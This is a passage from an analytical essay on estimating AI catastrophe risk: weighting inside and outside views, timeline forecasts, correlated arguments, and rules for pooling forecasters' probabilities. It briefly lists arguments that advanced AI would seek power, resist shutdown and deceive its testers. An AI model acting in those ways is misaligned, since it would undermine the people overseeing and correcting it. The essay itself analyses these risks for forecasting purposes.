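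Averaging a good model with a bad one can also make the forecast worse. Suppose a mechanic who has opened the engine gives a car a 5% chance of breaking down this month, while a table of breakdowns for old cars gives 45%. Equal weights produce 25%, which is much too high if the mechanic is right. But the owner may not know which forecast to trust. If the car doesn't break down, the two forecasts have Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.0025 and 0.2025. These average 0.1025, while a forecast of 25% scores 0.0625. If the car does break down, the 25% forecast is also better than the average of the two scores by 0.04. So averaging is better than picking one of the two at random, but an owner who can tell which forecast is better should use that one.

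### An inside view and two outside views in one model

In 2023, the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project published an interactive model, built in Analytica, that combines inside and outside views. For the inside view, the user gives a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises, and the model multiplies them. The user can also include the answers of researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report and choose how much weight to give each reviewer.

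For the outside view, she enters two numbers between 0 (the considerations imply no risk) and 1 (they imply certain catastrophe). The project suggests first considering comparisons with new intelligent species, earlier arguments about extinction, long-range predictions in general, and predictions about transformative technologies, among others. It warns that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them.

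The model then takes a weighted average. The outside view has a weight of 1, and the user chooses the weight of the inside view. Suppose the chain gives 5% and her outside views average 1%. The result is 4% if she gives the chain three times as much weight, and 3% if she weights them equally. If her outside views average 20% instead, the same weights give 8.75% and 12.5%.

Participants at a workshop on the model recommended a ratio of 1 to 1, which gives the outside view more weight than the default setting does. They pointed out that financial markets had not reacted as if transformative AI were near, and that few people outside the field had examined the arguments closely. They also noted that there is no sign of alien civilisations. An AI that took over from its makers might still be visible, even if such civilisations tend to destroy themselves. All three points suggest a lower risk,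 but a user who starts from the fate of less capable species would get a higher one from the same ratio.

The project reports several results for the inside view alone, depending on whose answers the user selects and whether she includes uncertainty about them.

| Selection | Risk of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All reviewers, each with their own six answers | Median of 9.15% |
| The reviewers' median for each premise, plus the spread among reviewers | 10% chance of a figure above 17%, 5% chance of one above 27% |
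| A group of experts the project does not specify, plus their spread | Median of about 1%, 10% chance of a figure above 15% |
| Carlsmith's answers, with no spread | 5% |
| Carlsmith's answers, with a very wide spread | Median of about 0.75% |

The 9.15% comes from multiplying each reviewer's own answers. When the user includes the spread, the model treats the six premises as independent, which lowers the median but barely changes the mean, as in Froolow's simulation. The project calls the apparent fall in risk an illusion and notes that a list of conditions for survival would make risk appear to rise instead.

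Harms objects to taking an outside view of a single step deep inside a chain. The Analytica model avoids this by averaging the outside view with the chain's final result. Its builders thought it close to impossible to integrate the two kinds of view more deeply. Users must choose the outside numbers and the weights without guidance, so two people who agree on all six premises can still get very different answers.

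The project also aimed to average over different structures, since it saw no reason to assume Carlsmith's was the right one, but it built only his. Averaging could change the estimate considerably. Soares's illustrative list of three conditions for survival implies a risk of 77.5% if all three are necessary. A forecaster who gives that list 10% of the weight and Carlsmith's chain 90% gets a risk of 12.3%, more than twice Carlsmith's figure.

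### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Other people's estimates can also serve as an outside view. Carlsmith originally put the risk at 5%, and he lowered his estimate only a little after the superforecasters who reviewed his report put it at 1%. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, so he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. And he saw the last premise, on whether losing power would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a question of ethics.

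He accepted that he had to lower his estimate at least a little. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less so. The size of the change depends on how surprising the result was, and he thought he would have expected lower numbers. Suppose he started at 10% and thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters would be less worried than he was. If higher numbers would have taken him to 14%, lower ones should take him to 9%, since 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%. An equal average of his 10% and the superforecasters' 1% would take him much further, to 5.5%.

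Allowing for disagreement in advance is a good reason for a small update, if he really did so. His point about the written arguments is less convincing, partly because he suspects that forecasters differ mostly in how much weight they give each consideration, and that this may be where successful forecasters have their greatest advantage. If so, their skill would show up in their numbers and hardly at all in their written reasons. Neither market expectations nor those of academic economists pointed to explosive growth from AI, and he took both as further signs that his inside view might be too high. Together with the superforecasters' numbers, they made him somewhat more sceptical of his own argument.

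### Adjustments to AI timeline models

Few people publish both the result of a detailed model of AI risk and their own final estimate. Forecasters of AI timelines do, so readers can see how far they trust their models. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. They used two models. The first extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The second starts from the date when AI masters a test of research engineering, then adds time for the skills the test leaves out. They also asked forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who used only the second model.

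The table includes their forecasts from April 2025 and two from December 2025, when Lifland and Kokotajlo presented a new model. Its milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster and date | Median from the model | Final median | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | 2027 and 2028 | 2030 | 2 to 3 years later |
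| Jurkovic, April 2025 | 2027 and 2027 | 2028 | 1 year later |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year later |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | About 1.5 years later |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year later |

All five adjustments are towards later dates. Lifland thought his models might use a poor framework or omit something important, and other methods suggested later dates. FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* argues that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

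Lifland's caution soon looked justified. In May 2025, he corrected both models after feedback, and their medians moved to 2029 and 2030, close to the 2030 he had already given. Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Halfway there, in their example, the code gave a speedup of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The error, a calculation error of the kind Ord and colleagues warn about, shifted the median by about nine months.

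Some adjustments favour a faster future. In December 2025, the model gave a 43% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years, and Lifland raised it to 60%. The model left out the ways in which AI could speed up the design and production of chips, and he knew that this omission made its estimate too low. His adjustment to the dates for unknown mistakes was more of a guess. He also widened the range of dates, moving the date by which an automated coder was 90% likely from 2062 to 2085.

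New evidence soon moved the forecasts as much as these adjustments had. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mostly because AI was improving at coding faster than they had expected. FutureSearch notes that the other forecasters had drifted towards its later date in the year before this reversal. A correction for unknown errors can therefore be reasonable at the time and still make the forecast less accurate.

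A simpler model can also be too confident. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of this happening before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain, but he had no considered probabilities to compare with the model's.

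Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project began to average over methods explicitly. Each forecaster chose weights for three ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive: the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo, who had objected to intuitive weights in 2021, gave the most weight to the effect on programmers because he considered it the clearest guide to when the coder will arrive. He then moved the combined result one month earlier to reflect how closely events had followed a scenario he had helped to write. Lifland again moved his result later, but by less than he had for the first models because people had tested the new one more thoroughly.

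A third forecaster at the project thought the combined model was too confident. He cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He would have got about the same numbers by giving 20% weight to a more sceptical model that put the chance at 20% by the first date and 40% by the second.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed. All three methods also feed into the same larger model, so a mistake there would affect them all.

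## Arguments that rest on the same assumptions

The near-agreement between Kokotajlo's three methods is stronger evidence if the methods could have gone wrong for different reasons. The same is true of arguments, so someone who has read five arguments for AI risk has to decide how much the fifth adds to the first four.

### When arguments multiply

Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. With two pieces of evidence,

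new odds = old odds × ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first.

A forecaster can weigh the second piece of evidence without considering the first only if the two are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Two smoke alarms often sound together because both detect fires, and this doesn't make the second alarm weaker evidence. But if steam from one shower can set off both, they can also sound together when there is no fire, so the second alarm is weaker evidence than the first.

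A forecaster who puts the risk at 5% has odds of 1 to 19. Five independent arguments that each double the odds multiply them by 2⁵ = 32, which gives 32 to 19, or 63%. If all five restate one piece of evidence, such as one experiment that five writers have described, the odds double only once, which gives 2 to 19, or 9.5%.

### How many independent arguments a list is worth

Most lists fall somewhere between these extremes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, with n sources and a correlation of ρ between the errors of each pair,

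effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each source's error has variance σ², the average of all n has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent sources has variance σ²/m, and setting the two equal gives m.

Ten arguments correlated at 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and no number of them can be equivalent to more than 2, because the limit is 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler describe upper bounds of this kind as "remarkably low".

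*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) lists the assumptions behind models like this one: the errors average zero and follow a joint normal distribution, every source has the same error variance, every pair of sources has the same error correlation, and the person combining the sources has no prior information. If the variances differ, the formula holds only for errors rescaled to a common size, according to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026).

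The formula is only a rough guide for arguments, because nobody can measure their errors. In a simple normal model of a yes-or-no claim, five equally strong arguments move the log-odds as far as the effective number of independent arguments would. The table applies this to five arguments that each double the odds, starting from a probability of 5%.

| Correlation | Effective number | Resulting risk |
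|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 9.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which few people would notice in a list of arguments, removes almost half of the increase.

Researchers can measure the overlap when the same sources answer many questions with known answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges to check product labels. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, although it still did better than any single judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so even quite different systems shared many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel drawn from seven model families did not meaningfully beat its best member.

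Overlap matters most when every source agrees. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. If the hidden factors behind their errors have a correlation of 0.5, all 14 are wrong 1.5% of the time. With that correlation, they are all right about 20% of the time, so a unanimous answer is about 13 times as likely to be right as wrong, compared with about 142,000 times if their errors were independent.

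### Experiments on double counting

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people allow for this kind of overlap. Four computers each drew a noisy signal about how many items an imaginary container held, and subjects estimated the number. One group saw all four signals. The other group saw the first signal and three averages, each of the first signal and one of the others.

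The second group had the same information, because its members could undo the averaging. If the first signal is 40 and a message is 60, the other signal in that message must be 80. With three messages of 60, the four signals are 40, 80, 80 and 80, and their average is 70. Someone who treats each message as a separate signal averages 40, 60, 60 and 60 and answers 55, which gives the first signal 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

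Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0, for the correct average, to 1, for complete double counting. Over ten tasks, the median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate signals. In the example, a score of 0.68 corresponds to an answer of about 60. Tripling the stakes made almost no difference, and people did not improve over the ten rounds. But people varied a good deal, and when Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model with two types of people, about 17% answered almost correctly and the other 83% had an average score of 0.79.

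Most people could do the arithmetic. The median score fell to zero in a simpler version of the task, and drawing people's attention to the overlap had a large effect. The mistake seems to come mainly from not noticing the overlap, which is encouraging because forecasters can look for it. But the experimenters told their subjects exactly how each message was made, and no one can tell forecasters exactly how each argument about AI was made.

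Investors in a laboratory make a similar mistake. In *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) gave people pairs of investment problems with the same possible returns but different correlations between the assets. People often treated related assets as unrelated, or split their money equally. The mistake doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018), people who knew whether two lotteries were linked saw results from both and then valued one of them. They showed no sign of correlation neglect.

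### What arguments about AI have in common

Several of the main arguments for AI risk assume that advanced systems will pursue goals over long periods, including the arguments that AI would seek power, resist being shut down and deceive its testers. If developers mostly build systems without lasting goals, all of these arguments weaken at once.

Other arguments assume that capabilities will grow quickly. They include the worries that safety research won't finish in time, that small failures won't come early enough to serve as warnings, and that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Others assume that institutions are weak, so that companies race, governments act too late and careless developers go ahead anyway. Soares's example of the US response to COVID supports all of these, but it is only one piece of evidence.

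Reasons for doubting AI risk can also share assumptions. A sceptic may point out that earlier predictions of doom failed, that new technologies usually take decades to change society, and that nothing like an AI takeover has ever happened. These arguments all assume that AI will resemble what came before it. She may add that people will learn from small accidents, that governments will have time to respond, and that researchers will keep improving their methods. These all assume gradual progress. Superforecasters' low estimates and the lack of any sign of alarm in market prices may also reflect the same widespread expectation that AI will be an ordinary technology.

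Arguments that share an assumption may each add something if the assumption is true, unlike arguments that restate the same evidence. Suppose the risk starts at 5%, every assumption has a 50% chance of holding, and each argument doubles the odds if its assumption holds and does nothing otherwise. The resulting risk depends on whether the arguments share one assumption or have separate, independent ones.

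| Number of arguments | All assumptions certain | One shared assumption | A separate assumption for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 34% | 25% |
| 10 | 98% | 52% | 60% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 52% | 95% |

With five arguments, sharing an assumption produces the higher estimate, because there is an even chance that all five work together. So a forecaster who discovers a shared assumption shouldn't automatically lower her estimate. But however many arguments she adds, the estimate can't go above 52.5%, halfway between 5% and 100%. After the first ten, she would learn far more by investigating the assumption than by reading another argument that depends on it. If the assumption turned out to be false, her estimate would return to 5%.

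### Why counting arguments fails

Suppose two people start with a 0.1% estimate of AI risk and accept the same nine arguments for it, each of which doubles the odds on its own. The first treats the arguments as independent, so she multiplies her odds by 512 and gets 34%. The second thinks they are only three distinct points, each stated in three ways, so he multiplies his odds by 8 and gets 0.8%. They agree on the strength of each argument, so discussing the arguments one at a time would not reveal why their estimates differ.

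Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone who starts at 50% and accepts nine reasons for doubt, each of which halves the odds, will arrive at 0.2% if she treats them as independent. If the nine also fall into three groups of reasons that amount to the same point, she should halve the odds only three times, which gives 11%.

The length of a list of arguments depends partly on how finely the author divides the points and how long the author spent looking for them, but a long list can still be persuasive. The Rotman School of Management describes an experiment in which people who were not very involved in an issue found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Involved readers also found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three, but nine weak ones put them off.

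Forecasters can also undercount the evidence. A sceptic who dismisses five independent arguments as the same speculation in different words will estimate 9.5% when she should estimate 63%. Two arguments with opposite weaknesses can even count for more than two independent ones. If their correlation is −0.5, they count as four. For example, a warning about a sudden AI takeover may fail if progress is slow, and a warning about people gradually losing influence may fail if it is fast. It would be surprising if both failed for those reasons.

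Another mistake is to treat separate arguments as if the conclusion needed all of them to be true. In one online exchange about AI, a sceptic told his opponent that ten points, each 75% likely to be true, gave a probability of only 5% (0.75¹⁰ is 5.6%). Multiplying them this way is correct only if the conclusion needs all ten. His opponent answered that some of the points were alternatives, in which case rejecting one would lower the conclusion's probability much less.

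### Many weak arguments or one strong one

In 2013, Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training and former GiveWell analyst, argued for relying on many independent weak arguments instead of one relatively strong one. He had tried relying on one strong argument for questions such as what kind of AI people would build by default, and his views kept changing as he learned more. He noticed that some people whose predictions held up better than his seemed to combine many considerations that he would have ignored.

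His main example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises earnings. He gave six arguments for it, including that graduates in these subjects earn more, that many well-paid jobs need the skills, and that conventional wisdom supports the claim. Each argument has an obvious reply. For instance, the graduates may earn more because they were more able to begin with. But if each reply has a 50% chance of succeeding, and the replies are independent, the chance that all six succeed is only about 1.6%.

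Sinick settled on about 90% confidence rather than 98% because some of the replies were related. Those numbers are consistent if there is roughly a 9% chance that a common flaw defeats all six arguments. The chance that there is no such flaw but the replies all succeed separately adds 1.4 percentage points, for a total of about 10%.

Readers thought he had underestimated how much his arguments overlapped. One pointed out that his first two arguments were related, since graduates in quantitative subjects earn more partly because well-paid jobs require their skills. Another gave the example of someone who reads one book on nutrition and comes away with a dozen arguments for a low-carbohydrate diet. The same reader warned that people surrounded by supporters of one side will hear more weak arguments for it, and that weak arguments are easier to invent than strong ones for a conclusion someone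 already likes.

Sinick accepted that overlap and selection were serious weaknesses, and gave his own example. An investor likes a company because its sector is growing, her colleagues are enthusiastic, its plan looks good and impressive people are joining. If the sector is in a bubble, that one fact could explain all four. He suggested checking whether the arguments would all fail for the same reason. If so, together they probably give little more support than one would. He also recommended deriving four to eight independent predictions from a claim and then checking them, which leaves less room for choosing convenient arguments afterwards.

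In a different example, Sinick had become slightly more open to the physicist Roger Penrose's views on consciousness because great physicists are often right, though he still thought the views very unlikely. Yudkowsky objected that Penrose was simply wrong, and that anyone collecting weak arguments could find a great many against him. Sinick agreed that the arguments as a whole pointed against Penrose, but said that even an argument that seems to fail deserves some weight if it might be right.

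Probability theory favours neither one strong argument nor many weak ones, as another reader noted. Four independent arguments that each double the odds have the same effect as one that multiplies them by 16. But a single hidden flaw can defeat one strong argument, while many weak ones are unlikely to all fail unless something connects them. Sinick ended up recommending both approaches together, which seems right for AI, where many of the weaker arguments on each side depend on the same few assumptions. To find those assumptions, a forecaster needs to examine the weaker arguments as carefully as people usually examine a single strong one.

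### Modelling the overlap

Forecasters can also put the connections into a formal model. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the AI risk management group SaferAI, complain that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook how events depend on each other. They also note that some attempts to quantify a system's safety combine arguments as if they were independent.

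A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an event or a fact and each arrow shows that one affects the probability of another. If two newspapers report the same failed safety test, the diagram has one node for the test and arrows from it to both reports. The calculation then counts the test only once, because anyone who knows the result learns nothing more from either report.

The forecaster must supply the diagram and a probability for every node under each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Touzet and colleagues illustrate the method with a network linking misalignment, insufficient testing and attacks by outsiders to harmful outcomes. If the three causes are independent and each points directly to the harm, the network needs 11 probabilities, one for each cause and eight for the harm. With ten causes, it would need 1,034. Leaving out an arrow also reintroduces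 the assumption of independence, and the diagram is hard to check against evidence.

A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint probability, without requiring the forecaster to know why the events are connected. For example, two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will fail together 1% of the time if they are independent. In a Gaussian copula, which uses the normal distribution's pattern of dependence, a correlation of 0.5 raises this to 3.2%. The forecaster must choose both the correlation and the type of copula, and a different type could give a different answer for the same correlation.

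Markov chains model events that happen in sequence by making the probability of each stage depend on the outcome of the previous one. Dependence over time can be easy to miss, as in Touzet and colleagues' example of criminals trying to get past an AI system that detects fraudulent emails. A model that treats every attempt as independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach, because the criminals learn from their failures.

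All of these tools need numbers for the dependence, and for AI those numbers would have to come mostly from people's judgment. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) found in *Assessing dependence* that asking people directly for a correlation gave less variable answers than deriving it from other questions. Experience with the quantities helped somewhat, and so did averaging answers from several methods. But forecasters have no experience of AI catastrophes, and small differences in judgment can matter. If a forecaster can say only that the correlation between the two safeguards is between 0.2 and 0.8, the Gaussian copula gives a chance of anywhere from 1.7% to 5.6% that both fail.

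## Rules for merging several people's probabilities

Evidence can overlap between people as well as between arguments. Two forecasters who both put a risk at 5% may have read the same report, or each may know something the other doesn't. Anyone who merges their numbers has to guess which is true, and the usual pooling rules are based on different guesses.

### Four rules applied to 0.12% and 20%

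The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean. For n forecasters with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The median is the middle value when the probabilities are sorted, or the average of the middle two if the number of forecasters is even.

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the forecasters' odds, o₁ to oₙ, and takes the nth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

Averaging the log-odds gives the same answer. Extremising goes one step further and multiplies that average by a factor d greater than 1, which moves the result further from 50%:

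pooled log-odds = d × (average of the log-odds).

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic ended at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. Their log-odds are −6.72 and −1.39, which average −4.06. The last row of the table uses d = 1.29, a factor for two forecasters from a theorem discussed below.

| Rule | Pooled risk |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% |
| Median | 10% |
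| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
| Extremised log-odds, d = 1.29 | 0.5% |

The highest answer is almost twenty times the lowest. The median matches the arithmetic mean only because there are two forecasts. If a third person said 1%, the median would be 1%, even if the concerned forecaster moved from 20% to 90%.

The choice of rule matters much less when forecasters are closer together. Four published estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war range from 0.39% to 2.21%. Their arithmetic mean is 1.1%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 0.84%.

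### What each rule assumes

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives exactly the right probability, then check the results by simulation. The arithmetic mean is right when the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. Suppose someone asks a yes-or-no question about "Cambridge" without saying whether they mean the English city or the American one. If the probability of "yes" is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and each city is equally likely to be the one meant, the overall probability is 55%.

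Adding the log-odds is right when two forecasters have independent evidence about the same case and both started at 50%. For example, one AI model might be given a picture and another the text that goes with it. If each gives a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%, whereas any average would still be 80%.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses a coin to explain why it matters whether forecasters' evidence overlaps. The coin's bias is unknown, and every bias is equally likely. Two forecasters each see it land heads once, so each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. When they pool what they know, the right probability is still 2/3 if they watched the same toss, but 3/4 if they watched different tosses.

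Adding their log-odds would give 4/5, which is too high even if the two forecasters saw different tosses. Both tosses reveal something about the same hidden bias, so they are not fully independent evidence about the next one. The average log-odds should instead be multiplied by about 1.58, which is between 1 (averaging) and 2 (adding).

Tammet and colleagues put all these rules into one family. With ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the two forecasters' log-odds,

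pooled log-odds = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂.

They tested equal weights in four situations. The last column applies the best weight in each to 0.12% and 20%.

| Situation | Best weight on each forecast | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both forecasters saw the same evidence | 0.5 | 1.7% |
| Each saw one shared and one private piece of evidence | 0.6 | 0.76% |
| Their evidence is independent | 1 | 0.03% |
| Their evidence is independent, but each states only half the log-odds it justifies | 2 | 1 in 11 million |

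A fixed weight works perfectly in every case except the half-shared one, where the right correction depends on what the forecasters saw each time. A weight of 0.5 is also right when the forecasters have independent evidence but both state double the log-odds their evidence justifies, because halving undoes the exaggeration. So the same two numbers could call for very different answers, and the situation that produced them can't be identified from the numbers alone.

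### Extremising away from what?

The table assumes that both forecasters started at 50%, which is a strange starting point for human extinction. Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, define extremising more generally as a move away from a reference value, such as the forecasters' shared prior. In log-odds,

pooled = prior + d × (average − prior).

If d is less than 1, the formula pulls the average towards the prior, or "anti-extremises" it. With two forecasters and d = 2, it adds their evidence in full and counts the prior only once.

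| Shared prior | Pooled risk, d = 1.29 | Pooled risk, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.8% | 23% |

With a prior of 1%, extremising raises the estimate above the 1.7% from plain averaging. With a prior of 0.1%, even the sceptic's 0.12% is slight evidence for a catastrophe, and adding both forecasters' evidence in full gives a probability higher than either forecast. The 0.5% in the first table therefore depends as much on the prior as on the extremising factor, and people who disagree about AI risk may well disagree about the prior too.

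The order of the steps also matters. Powell and colleagues average the probabilities first and then extremise the log-odds of the result, because a single forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds and would make an average of log-odds infinite too. With a prior of 50% and d = 1.29, combining 0.12% and 20% in this order gives 5.6%, about ten times the result of averaging the log-odds first.

### Neyman and Roughgarden's factor

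The factor of 1.29 comes from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021). They imagine someone who receives several experts' estimates of a quantity, doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps, and wants a rule for combining the estimates that does as well as possible in the worst case. They score each rule by how much it reduces the expected squared error. A rule gets 0% if it is no better than the prior, and 100% if it is as good as an estimate from someone who knew everything the experts know between them.

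Without any restriction, no rule can guarantee more than 0%. Suppose two people each see a different fair coin land, and the question is whether the coins match. Each can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. A rule that receives only those two probabilities can't determine whether the coins match.

Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming that the experts' information is substitutable, meaning roughly that each extra expert adds less when more is already known. Their exact condition is that adding the same expert to any two groups must not make it harder for the first group to predict the second group's estimate. The coins break this condition because the first person's coin is useless until the second is known, when it settles the answer.

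Under this condition, they prove that moving the average of n estimates away from the prior by a factor of

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

guarantees more than plain averaging does.

| Experts | Pick one at random | Average | Extremised average | Factor d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 1.53 |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% | 1.58 |

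For two experts, no rule can guarantee more than 76%. As the number of experts grows, the factor approaches √3, or about 1.73. It stays this low because it is a compromise between 1, the right factor when all the experts have the same information, and n, the right factor when each holds a separate piece of a sum. In the coin example, a factor of 1.29 turns the average of 2/3 into 71.5%, which is wrong, but not badly wrong, whether the forecasters saw one toss or two.

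The theorem concerns averages of the estimates themselves, not of their log-odds. Applied literally to 0.12% and 20% with a prior of 50%, it gives −1.6%, which isn't a probability. Jaime Sevilla adapted the factor to log-odds, but Neyman warned him that the theorem had not been developed for that use and that the factor should ultimately come from data. So 0.5% is a reasonable illustration of mild extremising, but the theorem doesn't justify that figure.

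*Robust forecast aggregation* gives a less encouraging result for a yes-or-no question put to many experts whose evidence is independent given the answer and comes from the same unknown source. In the worst case, no rule for combining their probabilities does better in the long run than always saying 50%.

### Sevilla's case for the geometric mean of odds

In 2021, Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default rule. It had done better than the arithmetic mean in the largest test he knew of, and it agrees with Bayesian updating in a way explained below. He also argued that the arithmetic mean loses information from forecasters who give very low probabilities. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10% and a much better-informed insider puts it at 1 in 1,000. If the insider said 1 in 10,000 instead, the arithmetic mean would barely change from about 5%, but the geometric mean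 of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

A reader objected that the example was unfair because one expert in it knows more. She should therefore get more weight under any rule. Sevilla thought the example's point also held for equally knowledgeable experts, since an extreme forecast still contains information. That is true if people give extreme probabilities only when they have strong evidence, but some do so because they are overconfident.

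### Ord's objections

The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, replied with an example in which someone must choose between a certain benefit of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if it succeeds. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance and the other gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, so the gamble is worth about 25 and seems the better choice. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, so the gamble is worth only about 5. If the second expert said one in a billion, the geometric mean would favor the certain 10 even over a prize of 500,000. If the second expert said zero, no prize would be large enough. Ord thought this was crazy when another expert of equal standing says 10%.

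The 2023 project had forecasts nearly this extreme. The lowest final forecast among the sceptics was 0.0001%, and pooling it with a forecast of 20% gives 0.05% by the geometric mean of odds and 10% by the arithmetic mean. Analysts often replace zeros with a small number, but Powell and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. By the geometric mean of odds, pooling a zero with 20% gives 4.8% if the analyst replaces the zero with 1%, and 0.5% if she replaces it with 0.01%.

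Another reader told Ord that practised forecasters almost never disagree so widely unless one of them has seen something decisive, in which case the extreme forecast deserves its influence. Ord said that scientists often calculate a chance of one in a trillion and report that as the probability without allowing for mistakes in the model. *Probing the Improbable* describes this error, so he has good reason to worry about it. A very low forecast should have this much influence only if the forecaster has already allowed for being wrong.

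Ord also showed that the right average depends on the question. If two experts put an institution's yearly chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%, their estimates imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected lifetime is 505 years, but the arithmetic mean of the yearly risks implies about 20 years and the geometric mean of odds about 100. As in the earlier example of a superintelligence that may be dangerous, the risk falls with each year of survival, here from 5.05% in the first year to about 0.5% after thirty years.

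His most general objection uses three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Alice, Bob and Carol get one each, and the highest card wins. Each player sees only their own card. Alice gives Carol a 50% chance of winning, so Alice doesn't have the King. Bob also says 50%, so he doesn't have it either. Carol must have the King, and the right answer is 100%, but any average of 50% and 50% is 50%. This example violates the substitutes condition, as the matching coins do, but it shows that a rule needs some assumption about what the forecasters know.

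Sevilla accepted much of this. He kept the geometric mean of odds as his default for combining estimates from people who have already taken everything they know into account. He recommended the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and the median for groups with unreliable outliers that cannot be removed. He also admitted he couldn't say exactly when each rule is best.

### Updating and regrouping

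A pooling rule agrees with Bayesian updating if people get the same result whether they pool their probabilities before or after seeing new evidence. If both forecasters agree that new evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 4, the forecast of 0.12% becomes 0.48% and the forecast of 20% becomes 50%.

| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.5% | 6.5% |
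| Arithmetic mean | 31% | 25% |

Despite its apparent failure, the arithmetic mean is consistent with Bayesian updating if the weights are the forecasters' probabilities of being right and change with the evidence. One of Sevilla's critics pointed out that evidence should shift weight towards the forecaster who found it less surprising, as it does between models. If each forecaster began with a 50% chance of being right, Bayes' rule now gives the concerned forecaster 61% and the sceptic 39%. With those weights, the arithmetic mean of 0.48% and 50% is 31%, the same as pooling before updating. The geometric mean is consistent with Bayesian updating only if the weights stay fixed, which is odd if some forecasters predicted the news better than others.

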